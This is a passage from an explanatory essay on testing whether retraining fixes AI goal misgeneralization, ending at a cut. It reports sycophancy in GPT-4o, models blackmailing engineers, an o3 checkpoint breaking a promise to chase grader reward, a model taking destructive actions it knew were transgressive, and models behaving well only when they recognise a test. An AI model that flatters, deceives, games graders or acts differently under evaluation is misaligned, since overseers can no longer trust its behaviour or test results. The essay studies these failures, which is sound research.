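Some of the improvement could also come from a loss of skill. The repaired models followed precise instructions less well in all ten cases. For five failures, including hidden instructions and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), the instruction-following score fell by 9.5 to 12 points. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that damaged the model's abilities, but at these sample sizes their check could miss drops of up to about 11 to 13 points. A model that follows fewer instructions of any kind will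 follow fewer harmful ones. Researchers could test for this by giving the original and repaired models harmless instructions in the same format as the attacks.

In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't had most of its usual safety training. It tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 examples and scored 65% for alignment in a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released model. This is promising for so little data, but Claude Sonnet 5 was trying to improve that same audit score, so the experiment has no independent test like the audits of the small models.

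None of this shows why the original models failed. The agents looked for any training that improved the results, and training can do that without reversing the cause of the failure. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the repairs would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

### Flattery in GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT, that made the model much more inclined to flatter users, confirm their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. The company began to withdraw the update three days later. Its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed this behaviour to too much focus on short-term feedback.

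OpenAI published the longer account on 2 May. The update had combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also thought that user ratings had probably amplified the shift, because they can favour agreeable answers.

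Returning to the earlier model restored more balanced answers, which is good evidence that something in the update was responsible, but it doesn't show which part. OpenAI inferred which part from what it knew about the changes, and neither post reports retraining the model with the changes removed one at a time.

Even that test could be hard to interpret. Suppose the old training favours a candid answer over a flattering one by 1 point, and each of three changes shifts the balance 0.4 points towards flattery (invented figures). The candid answer still leads by 0.6 with any one change and by 0.2 with any two, but flattery leads by 0.2 with all three. Testing each change alone would reveal no problem, while removing any one of them from the full update would fix it, so each change would seem to be the cause. OpenAI would have to compare both kinds of test to see that the combination was responsible.

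If OpenAI's account is right, this was mainly a specification failure, because users gave high ratings to some of the behaviour the company didn't want. More varied conversations wouldn't have helped if users had rated flattery highly in those too. OpenAI's tests before release didn't reveal the problem. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release process included no evaluation for flattery.

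### Goblins in GPT-5

GPT-5.1 mentioned goblins and gremlins unusually often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to "Nerdy", an optional personality for ChatGPT. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so these mentions were about 78 times as frequent per response with Nerdy as without it.

This pattern could have come from the personality's instructions, which asked for playful language, so OpenAI also examined how the rewards scored answers to the same reinforcement learning task with and without creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward for the Nerdy personality tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher. This is much better evidence than timing alone, but answers that mention goblins may also be more playful in other ways. Replacing "goblin" with an ordinary word and scoring the same answer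 again would show whether the reward favoured the word itself.

OpenAI also investigated why goblins appeared when users hadn't chosen the Nerdy personality, since the reward applied only with that personality. It measured the rate of creature words through training with and without the Nerdy instructions, and the two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI concluded that the habit had spread from answers given with the instructions to answers given without them. It also found many examples of creature words in the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, so training on one model's answers may have helped pass the habit to the next.

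On this account, both kinds of failure occurred. The reward favoured goblins under Nerdy, which was a specification failure, and the habit then generalized to settings where that reward had never applied. However, both rates could also have risen because another part of the training favoured creature words everywhere. OpenAI could separate these explanations by repeating the training without the Nerdy reward, but doesn't report doing so.

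OpenAI's repairs don't answer the question. When it withdrew Nerdy in March 2026, GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins less often, but this only showed that fewer conversations included the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI also filtered creature words out of its training data and removed the reward that favoured goblins. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had the Nerdy personality. OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to discourage these mentions. If a later model loses the habit, we won't know whether removing the reward or filtering the data was responsible, because OpenAI did both.

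### Where the evidence conflicts

The controlled studies and the investigations of deployed models have opposite weaknesses. Højmark and colleagues could compare two copies of a model that differed only in how their documents described the grader and its rival, but they had to choose the conflict in advance. OpenAI started with failures that nobody had planned to look for, in models that had gone through the full mixture of real training. It could show that the April update made GPT-4o more flattering and that a reward tended to favour goblins, but not how much each part of the training contributed to either problem. Kutasov and colleagues took an intermediate approach. They started with a failure in a production model and then retrained the model, but they didn't repeat the capability training that might have contributed to the failure.

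The studies' results seem to conflict on whether training on a particular failure produces a general improvement. Chen and colleagues' repairs carried over to new benchmarks and audits, whereas training on situations like the blackmail tests barely improved Claude's behaviour elsewhere. The results probably differ because each of Chen and colleagues' audits targeted the same failure as the repair, while Anthropic's covered many kinds of misbehaviour. Chen and colleagues also used several benchmarks at once, and found no general improvement when they used only one.

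A disagreement about the variety of safety training is harder to resolve. Kutasov and colleagues found that more diverse safety training improved behaviour in unfamiliar situations, but Højmark and colleagues expect a reward-seeking model to pass such training without changing its goal. A model that had learned better values and one that had learned to recognize what safety graders reward could both stop blackmailing engineers. Researchers could run the test with opposing beliefs on copies of a model from before and after the diverse training. If the training had only taught the model what graders reward, the model should still become much less honest when it comes to believe that the grader rewards finishing the task.

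## What a vanished failure does and does not show

After extra training, Claude Sonnet 4 almost stopped misbehaving in Anthropic's blackmail tests, and CoinRun agents that trained with some scattered coins ran past coins much less often. These results don't show that the systems now have the right goal.

In an invented example, researchers train ten CoinRun agents with the coin always at the right-hand end, and nine of them ignore the coin when it is moved. They train ten more with scattered coins, and only one ignores it. If scattering the coins made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance about once in 900 experiments. The researchers can conclude that scattering the coins changed how often this training process produces this failure on this test.

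The result doesn't show that scattering coins always works, because one of the new agents still failed. Another network or algorithm might respond differently. The result also doesn't cover other failures, such as dying more often, or tests that change something other than the coin's position.

### Other goals that fit the new levels

Scattering the coins penalizes an agent for running to the end, but not for following some other proxies. If the coin is the only gold-coloured object in the game, an agent that heads for anything gold will earn the full reward wherever the coin lies. The table compares this proxy with two others.

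| What the agent does | Coin always at the end | Coins scattered | Test that could expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs to the right-hand end | Full reward | Misses many coins | Move the coin |
| Heads for anything gold | Full reward | Full reward | Offer a silver coin and a gold crate |
| Runs right until it sees a coin, then takes it | Full reward | Full or nearly full reward | Start it mid-level, with the coin out of view to its left |

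The agent in the last row does well because the character always starts at the far left, so every coin is somewhere to its right. Testing this agent needs care because an agent with no memory might have the coin as its goal and still be unable to search in both directions.

A level can distinguish the intended goal from one proxy but not from another. Scattering the coins raises the share of levels that distinguish the coin from the right-hand end, but still no level distinguishes the coin from other gold objects. Scattering the coins in more levels would therefore never teach the agent to ignore gold crates.

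One clear conflict can show that an agent doesn't reliably pursue the intended goal, but to show that it does, researchers have to rule out every rival objective that matters. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that other objectives might explain their agents' behaviour, and say that for their purposes it was enough to show that a plausible proxy exists. That isn't enough to support a claim of successful repair, although researchers making such a claim can ignore proxies that will never conflict with the intended goal in use, such as a preference for gold in an agent that will never meet a gold crate.

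### Causes and remedies

Retraining produces a new agent, whose behavior is only indirect evidence about why the old one behaved as it did. A remedy can also work without reversing the cause, just as aspirin can cure a headache that wasn't caused by a lack of aspirin.

In the game with cheese on a dish, more than one remedy helped with the same failure. Agents stopped going to the empty dish when enough training levels had the cheese elsewhere, and they also became more robust when the researchers made the dish less conspicuous. The failure seems to have depended on both the narrow range of levels and the strong cue, so neither was the only cause.

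Even when researchers know which part of the retraining fixed a failure, they may not know why it worked. For example, if agents run past moved coins because they don't recognize them, training with scattered coins might help mainly by teaching the network to recognize coins in new places. To test this, researchers could train a network to report the positions of scattered coins in still images, but keep the coin at the end of every level it plays during training. If the agent then went for moved coins in testing, poor recognition was probably a large part of the problem.

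Two further controls would strengthen a causal claim. Researchers could add an equal amount of irrelevant variety, such as new backgrounds, and check that the failure remains. They could also take the successful training setup, put the coins back at the end, and check that the failure returns. These controls would show what makes the training process go wrong. To explain a particular agent, researchers would still have to examine that agent, as Mini and colleagues did when they changed the activity inside a maze-solving network.

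### Was the reward or the generalization at fault?

Whether a failure counts as goal misgeneralization or specification failure can depend on how the reward would have scored situations that never came up in training, even when broadened training removes the failure and goal misgeneralization seems the natural label.

Shah and colleagues imagine an AI system that learns to write pull requests, which are proposed changes to a software project. Programmers judge the requests and merge the good ones. The system ends up pursuing clicks on the "merge" button. At first, the best way to get clicks is to write useful code. Later, the system hacks into financial systems, steals billions of dollars and bribes people to merge everything it submits.

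If the system got a merge through bribery, whether the specification was wrong or the goal misgeneralized depends on what the training reward was for. If it was for a click on the button, the merge would have scored highly, and the specification was wrong. If it was for code that a programmer judged useful, the merge would have scored badly, and the goal misgeneralized. Because nobody took a bribe during training, both descriptions fit every score the programmers gave, and the choice between them can't have affected what the system learned.

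Another approach is to ask whether any of the feedback in training was wrong. The answer depends on what feedback should judge. Suppose the system wrote good code only because it knew that programmers were checking, and was already planning the theft. Rewarding that code was correct if feedback should judge only actions, but a mistake if it should also judge the reasons behind them. Some scores in a large training set will also be wrong by any standard, so we would still have to decide whether they mattered.

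*Outer vs inner misalignment* suggests asking how much the training rewards would have to change to prevent the misbehaviour. The reward was the main cause if correcting a few scores would be enough, whereas the learner's biases were the main cause if the misbehaviour would survive large corrections. Researchers could measure this in a small system by retraining with 10, 100 and 1,000 corrected scores. The answer would be a matter of degree, since rewards and biases both contribute to everything an agent does.

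After an ablation, reporting which change worked, as in the four-cell comparison of levels and rewards, is therefore more informative than picking a label. The labels are more useful for planning. Developers need feedback that rewards the right things and models that apply what they learn from it in new situations.

### Do these agents have goals at all?

The word "misgeneralization" may suggest that an agent had the right goal and then extended it wrongly. In the forum post *Misgeneralization as a misnomer*, Nate Soares objects to this by describing two AI systems that both tell jokes and buy people flowers during training:

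- One cares about "making people happy", but its concept of happiness differs from ours in extreme cases. Once it is powerful enough, it locks everyone in separate cells and drugs them with opiates.
- The other never pursued happiness. It had a mixture of other desires, such as for energy and memory, that happened to produce kind behaviour in training. When it becomes more capable, the balance changes and the kindness mostly disappears.

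Soares compares the system with mixed desires to primates that evolved to reproduce and later invented condoms. The primates had never been pursuing the goal of spreading their genes, so they hadn't misunderstood it. He argues that repairing this system means getting it to start caring about a single concept, while repairing the other means giving it a more accurate concept.

Several readers defended the term "misgeneralization". They took "generalization" to mean only that an agent gets rewards in some situations and then acts in others, and "mis-" to mean that the programmers didn't want the result. One pointed out that "get the coin", "go right" and "maximize reward" all describe how a CoinRun agent behaves in training, and that moving the coin shows that "get the coin" doesn't always describe its behaviour. Another thought that having one wrong goal differs only in degree from having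 many small ones.

One of the researchers behind the 2022 CoinRun paper also replied that they would call the opiate case a specification failure, because the system still does well on the reward it was trained on. But they said their own definition of goal misgeneralization was flawed in many ways, partly because it is questionable to apply a reward function outside the training situations.

The readers are right that an experiment can show a change in behaviour without settling what is inside the network. Soares's distinction matters more when we want to predict what an agent will do next. Imagine one CoinRun agent that plans routes to the right-hand end, and another that has only two habits, running right and jumping at obstacles. Both would run past a moved coin. If the only way forward began with a few steps to the left, the planner would get through and the other agent would get stuck.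 Retraining with scattered coins might give the planner a new destination, but the other agent might only acquire a third habit, jumping at coins.

*Outer vs inner misalignment* defines a goal more strictly, as a network's internal representation of some feature of outcomes that is strongly correlated with how highly the policy values those outcomes. A final goal stays correlated with value after we account for other features, while an instrumental goal is valued mostly because it leads to something else. By this definition, a policy that has learned no goals is neither aligned nor misaligned.

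CoinRun is hard to fit to this definition, because the agent ran past the place where its value estimates were highest. Evidence about a goal inside a network is therefore much more convincing if it also predicts behaviour in tests the researchers haven't yet run.

### Would a capable agent work out what we meant?

A more intelligent agent might resolve the ambiguity by itself. If it found the coin in a new place, it could notice that the coin had always been at the right-hand end before, and that its past rewards don't show which one mattered. It could then try both or ask a person. An AI system that can do scientific research must be good at testing rival hypotheses, so perhaps the systems powerful enough to be dangerous are also the least likely to misgeneralize. Language models make this argument more plausible, because they already understand a lot about what people want.

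The weakness of this argument is that finding out what the designers meant is useful mainly to an agent that wants to do what they meant. An agent that wants to reach the right-hand end may understand that people hoped it would get the coin and still have no reason to turn back for it. If the coin was always at the end in training, both agents earned the same reward, so the argument assumes that training produced the cooperative one.

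Soares makes the same distinction between knowing and caring. He argues that a capable system will probably know that drugging everyone doesn't count as making them happy, but that developers still have to make it pursue the concept it understands. Shah and colleagues imagine a social assistant that knows its user would prefer a video call during the pandemic. Its goal is to book restaurants, though, so it falsely tells her that vaccinated people can't catch COVID. Understanding people better makes this system more persuasive but doesn't make it more likely to do what its user wants.

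The argument could still be right about some systems. If training teaches a model to treat instructions and rewards as evidence of what people want, a more intelligent model should interpret that evidence better. To test this, researchers could train models of several sizes on the same ambiguous task, ask each model which goal the designers intended, and separately record which goal it pursues. If larger models identified the intended goal and also switched to it, without having been trained on cases where it conflicts with the proxy, this would support the argument. If they identified the intended goal but kept pursuing the proxy, better understanding would not be enough to make them pursue the intended goal.

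Existing evidence shows that a model can know how it should behave and still behave otherwise. The late o3 checkpoint that Højmark and colleagues tested had read that OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty, but it usually broke its promise not to use a restricted tool when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its model Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that analysis of the model's internal activity indicated it knew at the time that these actions were transgressive. Neither case is the experiment we need, because the o3 checkpoint had no safety training and Mythos 5 was serving somebody's goal, though in an unacceptable way. Both still count against the idea that such knowledge reliably leads to better behaviour.

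### When a model can recognize the test

A model might also behave well only when it thinks it is being tested. "Do what the testers want during tests" is then another proxy, and no test that the model recognizes can expose it. Researchers had little reason to worry about this with the game-playing agents, but they do have reason to worry about it with language models.

Suppose we think there is a 10% chance that a model has a bad goal. A good model passes our test 95% of the time, and a bad one that doesn't recognize the test passes 10% of the time. After a pass, the chance that the model is bad falls to about 1%. Now suppose a bad model recognizes the test 80% of the time and always behaves well when it does. It passes with a probability of 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.82, so a pass lowers the chance that the model is bad only from 10% to about 9%.

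Current models are fairly good at recognizing tests when someone asks. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. For each model, they chose up to five questions that were good at drawing out its ability to tell the two apart. They measured this ability by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen evaluation transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen transcript of real use. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In all three families of closed models, the newest did best.

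The models also tended to rate real use as a possible test. In a separate experiment with real agent sessions, six models gave an average answer about halfway between "real use" and "test". A model that treats every situation as a possible test may also behave well in real use. A pass is misleading only to the extent that the model behaves differently in tests and in real use. Li and colleagues regard their scores as an upper limit on what models would notice without a prompt, as long as the models answer honestly.

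Checking whether a model mentions being tested isn't enough. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They compared each model's internal activity when the prompt said it was talking to a real user and when the prompt said it was talking to an AI evaluator. The difference gave them a direction in that activity to look for in other prompts. At the best layer of every model, this direction separated real chats from questions in an honesty test with an AUROC above 0.7. Yet an automated judge found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's answers to that test.

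The internal signal also poorly predicted which answers would mention a test, generally doing about as well as a random direction. It may partly track the differences in style and subject between real chats and test questions. But it has some connection with what models say about tests, because adding the evaluator side of the signal during generation made three of the four models in that experiment mention tests more.

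Developers see the problem in their newest models too. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 recognizes evaluations and reasons about being graded at significant rates, and that it doesn't always put this into words. Anthropic also found that Claude Sonnet 5 talked significantly more than earlier models about being evaluated. Heidari and colleagues describe a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

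It is less clear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews conflicting results. In one study, adding or removing reasoning about tests changed how often models took covert actions. In another, on open models trained to reason, it had at most small effects on their answers. Strengthening models' awareness of tests also shifted safety-related behaviour in different directions in different models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that a model's skill at spotting tests doesn't predict whether it will act on that recognition, or how well it can control doing so. So a high score on *EvalDetectBench* is a reason to distrust a pass, but it doesn't show that the model changed its behaviour because it recognised the test.

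A model's ability to recognise that it is being tested is a particular problem for retraining experiments because it can change during training. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 Anthropic report in which the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being evaluated rose from 20% to 80% during training. If a failure disappears while recognition rises, the model may have learned to behave better in general, or only when it recognises a test.

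Researchers can try to separate these explanations by suppressing the model's recognition of the test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users. The same adjustment could help check a repaired model. If the original failure came back, the repair probably depended on recognizing the test. Researchers would need equally large random adjustments as a control, because strong interference can damage a model in other ways. One of the models that Heidari and colleagues adjusted returned empty answers at some settings.

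### How common are such failures?

Even a perfectly controlled demonstration of goal misgeneralization doesn't show how often it occurs. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to produce it, so we can learn little from them about how likely it is in practice.

Unplanned failures have a similar problem. Shah et al. heard from a colleague about the agent that followed its partner to the wrong spheres. The failure is real, but nobody counted how many other agents had faced a comparable change and coped with it, so we can't calculate a failure rate from it.

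Theory doesn't give the rate either. Goal misgeneralization requires varied training and a proxy that matches the intended goal only in training. Langosco and colleagues expect both conditions to be common in realistic tasks, but even together they don't guarantee a failure, because the model might still learn the intended goal.

To get a rate, researchers could carry out the count of fixed training features that Shah and colleagues have called for. A study could work like this:

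1. Before looking at any failures, list features that never varied in training. In CoinRun these might include the coin's position, its colour, the number of coins and the side where the character starts.
2. Draw features from the list at random and change them one at a time, making sure that the agent can still perceive and reach its target.
3. Test agents from several seeds on each change, and sort the results into the intended behaviour, goal misgeneralization and capability failure.
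4. Report every feature tested, including those that caused no trouble.

If 3 of 60 features caused goal misgeneralization, the estimated rate would be 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 14%. This estimate would apply only to the listed features, and a good list is hard to write. For example, a coin's position could count as one feature or as two, height and distance. People will also tend to leave out features they have never thought of as changeable.

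The fraction also doesn't measure the risk in use. A failure that needs a gold crate may never happen if there are no gold crates, while a single feature that changes every day could cause constant failures. To estimate the risk, researchers would have to weight each feature by how often it changes after deployment and how much harm the failure does. They would also have to test some changes in combination, since Shah and colleagues worry that one failure could alter the world enough to trigger others.

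Repeating the count with models of several sizes would show whether failures become rarer as models become more capable. To test the idea that capable agents work out what we meant, the researchers would have to keep the training data equally ambiguous at every size. Otherwise, a larger model might do better because its training had included more of the changes.

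## What the experiments cost at frontier scale

The original experiments were cheap. Langosco and colleagues trained each CoinRun agent in about 30 hours on one V100 graphics processor. Comparing six training mixtures with five seeds each would mean training 30 agents, which would take about 900 hours on one V100. The main experiments in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* took about 1,200 hours on a newer processor, the A100, and the follow-ups in its appendices took another 2,660. Even at $2 an hour, a typical price for renting the faster H100, those 3,860 hours would cost less than $8,000.

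To compare this with a large language model, we can count operations, the individual additions and multiplications that a chip performs. A V100 can do at most about 1.25 × 10¹⁴ a second, so one CoinRun run uses at most

30 × 3,600 × 1.25 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 1.35 × 10¹⁹ operations.

The true number is lower, because no program runs a chip at its peak rate all the time. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that training xAI's 2025 language model Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ floating-point operations. That is enough for at least 37 million CoinRun runs, or 1.2 million repeats of the whole 30-agent comparison.

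The largest training runs of 2026 may be bigger than Grok 4's, which Epoch AI still listed as the largest known run in September 2026. Epoch AI found that training compute for frontier language models had grown about fivefold a year since 2020. None of the recent entries in its *Data Insights* includes an estimate of training compute for a closed model from 2026. Estimates for earlier closed models can also be rough, and Epoch AI marks its figure for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 as speculative, with a range from 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶.

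### The price of repeating a full run

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert operations into dollars with the formula

cost = operations / (peak rate × utilization × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour.

Utilization is the share of the chip's peak rate that the training program achieves. The assumed range for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, is 15% to 35%. At 35% utilization, a training run of Grok 4's size would take about 400 million GPU-hours on chips with a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. At $2 per GPU-hour, the run would cost about $800 million. At 15% utilization, it would cost nearly $1.9 billion.

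Comparing six mixtures with five seeds each would take thirty such runs and cost at least $24 billion. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and in 2025 it used roughly half of its compute to serve its products. If the split is the same this year, the comparison would use nearly all of OpenAI's compute for research and training.

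### Repeating only the later stages

If researchers suspect the fault lies in reinforcement learning, they can keep the pretrained model and repeat only the later training stages. How much this saves depends on those stages' share of the total, and public figures for that share differ enormously.

In its breakdown of OpenAI's 2024 spending, Epoch AI assumed that training the early reasoning models, such as o1 and o3, took between 1% and 30% as much compute as training the models they were based on. The coding company Cursor later reported much higher shares for its own models. *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) reports that Cursor scaled reinforcement learning 20 times further on the same pretrained model, and that post-training used more compute than pretraining. For Composer 2.5, which starts from Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.5, Cursor says that additional training and reinforcement learning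 accounted for 85% of the compute.

The table shows what 30 repeats of the later stages would cost, measured in full training runs.

| Case | Later stages' share of the total | Cost of 30 repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Early reasoning models, low assumption | 1% | 0.3 full runs |
| Early reasoning models, high assumption | 23% | 6.9 full runs |
| Composer 1.5 | Over 50% | More than 15 full runs |
| Composer 2.5 | 85% | 25.5 full runs |

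Cursor's figures can't be applied directly to OpenAI or Anthropic. Cursor specializes in coding and builds on a base model that another company pretrained, and the 85% includes training other than reinforcement learning. Epoch AI notes that there is little public data on scaling reinforcement learning, and that the method has probably become more efficient since o1 and o3. Still, it is no longer safe to budget for reinforcement learning as a small final step.

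The shares in the table also count operations, and an operation tends to cost more in reinforcement learning than in pretraining. The model has to write out its answers before it can learn from them, which uses the chips inefficiently. Denain and Wu assume chip utilization of 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning in their main text and 1% to 10% in their appendix. If utilization is 25% in pretraining and 10% in reinforcement learning, each reinforcement learning operation costs 2.5 times as much. A reinforcement learning stage with 30% as many operations as pretraining would then cost 75% as much.

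Repeating only the later stages of training also limits what we can learn. One of Anthropic's candidate explanations for Claude's blackmail was that the model had fallen back on what it learned from ordinary text, including science fiction. Repeating the reinforcement learning would not show what happens when that text is missing. The repeated runs would also share one pretrained network, so if the pretraining seed affects the result, they would understate how much it varies by chance.

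### What laboratories already spend on experiments

Frontier developers run many experiments. Denain and Wu compared the cost of final training runs, which produce the released models, with each company's total spending on compute for research and development.

| Company | Compute spending on research and development | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
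| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. These estimates are very uncertain. For instance, MiniMax's share falls to about 12% if its Hailuo video models are excluded, though this is a low estimate because the calculation still counts the research spending on Hailuo. The figures also measure money, and experiments probably get fewer operations per dollar than final runs because of failed jobs and waiting time.

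A laboratory could afford to repeat one final training run if it gave up some other research. Repeating all of OpenAI's final training runs of 2024 once would have cost about a tenth of its research and development budget, and repeating them 30 times would have cost nearly three times the whole budget.

Most existing experiments also have a different purpose. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas explains that a company wants to be sure it has the right algorithm before it pays for a long run. An experiment that finds a better training recipe can pay for itself in the next model, but one that finds out why the last model flattered its users may not, unless the company would otherwise have to withdraw another release.

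Retraining models at the scale of a few years ago is becoming much easier. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) calculates that the largest data centre of December 2025 could complete more than 20 such runs each month. A 30-run comparison at the scale of GPT-4, a frontier model in 2023, would therefore take at most six weeks there. Lee expects one Microsoft site to be able to do over 225 a month by the end of 2027. A large laboratory could therefore run full retraining experiments at this older scale, but it is harder to determine whether the results would hold for its current models.

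### Smaller models

To limit expense, researchers usually run the experiment on a small model and assume that a large one would respond the same way. The best evidence for this assumption in the studies covered earlier is modest. Repairs that Chen and colleagues' automated researchers found on small language models also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

That is a small jump compared with those between frontier models. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI historically used around 100 times as much training compute for each whole-numbered generation of GPT as for the one before, although GPT-5 broke the pattern. If a developer increases model size and data in equal proportion, 100 times the compute makes the model 10 times as large. Even the largest jump in those tests would cover less than one such generation.

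A small model may also be unable to learn the proxy that matters. If only a large model can tell a test from real use, broadened training could repair the small model's goal but teach the large one to behave well only when it recognizes a test. Researchers can look for a trend by repeating the ablation at three or four model sizes. If scattering the targets removes 90% of failures at the smallest size, 70% at the next and 40% at the next, they shouldn't expect it to work at the frontier. But the larger models use most of the compute, and Epoch AI cites testing whether algorithms scale well as one reason experiments need so much of it.

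### Branching from a checkpoint

Researchers can also start from a saved copy of the trained network and continue training with one part of the setup changed. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* did this for its longer runs, which took only 400 GPU-hours because the agents had already completed their first 200 million steps. The extra training was much shorter for the ACE agent in CoinRun, which collected noticeably more coins after 100,000 additional steps. At the speed of the original CoinRun runs, those steps would take about a minute.

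A branch tests whether training can correct a habit that has already formed, while a full ablation tests whether the habit would have formed at all. The results can differ in either direction. A mouse that always goes to the corner rarely finds cheese elsewhere, so it may not learn from levels that would have taught an untrained mouse. Conversely, a language model may learn to hold back a behaviour after a little extra training, even though the original cause is still there.

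We can get some of the missing information by branching at several points in training. Suppose researchers save copies of a CoinRun agent after 25%, 50% and 75% of training, then finish each run with scattered coins. The three branches take as much training as 0.75 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.5 full runs. If the first two learn to go for coins and the third doesn't, the habit probably became hard to reverse in the second half of training. Another branch that keeps the original levels would show whether the extra training alone made a difference.

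### Changing a few weights or the last layer

Retraining takes fewer resources when most of the network stays frozen. One common method leaves a large grid of weights W unchanged and adds the product of two thin grids, B and A, so the layer uses W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they contain about 131,000, or 0.8% as many.

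Freezing nearly all the weights saves about a third of the compute in a training step, much less than 99%. As a rough rule, a step has three parts that take equal compute: running the network forwards, passing the error back through its layers, and working out how to change each weight. Freezing removes most of the last part. Reinforcement learning also requires generating answers, and if that takes 70% of the compute, the saving drops to about 10%. The method mainly saves memory, which makes it practical to train and store many variants.

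If a failure vanishes after such a correction, a small change was enough to alter the behaviour, but full training might not have made the same change. If the failure remains, the correction may have been too small. Repeating the experiment with wider grids would help to rule that out.

Retraining only the last layer saves more, up to about two thirds of each training step, because the error no longer has to travel back through the rest of the network. It also tests specifically whether the frozen layers already carry the information that the new behavior needs. In the CoinRun agents of Langosco and colleagues, one shared network processes the image, and separate networks use its output to choose actions and estimate the value. Researchers could freeze the shared network and retrain only the layer that chooses actions on levels with scattered coins. If the agent then went for the coins, the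 frozen part must already have carried enough information about where they were.

Failure would be harder to interpret, because the shared network might not register coins in unusual places, or might register them in a form that one layer can't use. In the maze, Mini and colleagues could sometimes redirect the agent by changing a few channels in a middle layer, so a light repair could plausibly work there. But an ablation of the last layer can't show why the rest of the network learned what it did, because it doesn't retrain the rest.

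### Estimating influence without retraining

Influence methods try to predict what would happen if a training example were missing, without training again. Let θ be the trained weights, n the number of examples and L(z) the model's error on example z. Removing z changes the weights by approximately

Δθ ≈ (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇L(z),

where ∇L(z) is the direction in which the error on z rises fastest, and H describes how sharply the total error curves around θ. Researchers can then calculate how this shift would affect the behaviour they care about. For a large network H is far too big to compute exactly, so they have to approximate it.

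The estimate works for small changes to the data, but an ablation usually makes a large one. For example, a model with a single weight that learns the average of 90 ones and 10 zeros has a weight of 0.9. If we remove a single 1, the formula predicts a change of −0.001, and the true change is −0.00101. If we remove all 90 ones, the predictions add up to −0.09, but the weight falls to 0, a change of −0.9, which is ten times as large.

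Each of the 100,000 levels with a coin at the right-hand end contributes almost nothing by itself, since the others teach the same habit, so influence scores could rank every level as harmless. In reinforcement learning, an agent with different weights would also act differently and collect different examples, which the influence formula ignores. A high score is therefore a good reason to run an ablation on a group of examples, but a low score doesn't show that they are harmless.

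### Rewards, environments and time

Even with unlimited compute, broadened training needs unusual situations and correct rewards for them. Both are easy to produce in a maze, because a program can move the cheese and check whether the mouse has reached it.

For a language model, people may have to judge the unusual cases. Suppose researchers want 10% of a 100,000-task training set to separate the intended goal from a proxy. If an expert needs 10 minutes per task to decide what a good answer would be, the 10,000 tasks take about 1,670 hours. Having a second expert check each one doubles that. The most important judgments are also the hardest, as when OpenAI's labellers had to weigh helpfulness against harm.

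Developers also have to build the environments. A simulated office with email, files and colleagues takes far more work than a maze, and a careless version introduces unintended differences, such as a mailbox with no old messages. Simulators and models that generate environments can produce variety with less work, but somebody still has to check that the tasks are possible. If every situation that developers can build in advance is non-distinguishing, retraining won't help. For that case, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* points to research by Trinh and colleagues (2024), in which an agent detects that a situation is unfamiliar and can pay to ask an expert. That cost continues for as long as the system is in use.

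Delay may matter more to a company than either. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4.5's training run lasted 90 to 165 days. A laboratory with enough chips can train several variants at once, but it can't design the second experiment until it has seen the results of the first. Three rounds at that length would take 9 to 16 months, not counting the tests in between. Epoch AI also attributes about a third of the growth in training scale since 2018 to longer runs. The company may have replaced the model by the time a careful ablation explains a failure, much as GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found the source of the goblins.

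### The number of features to separate

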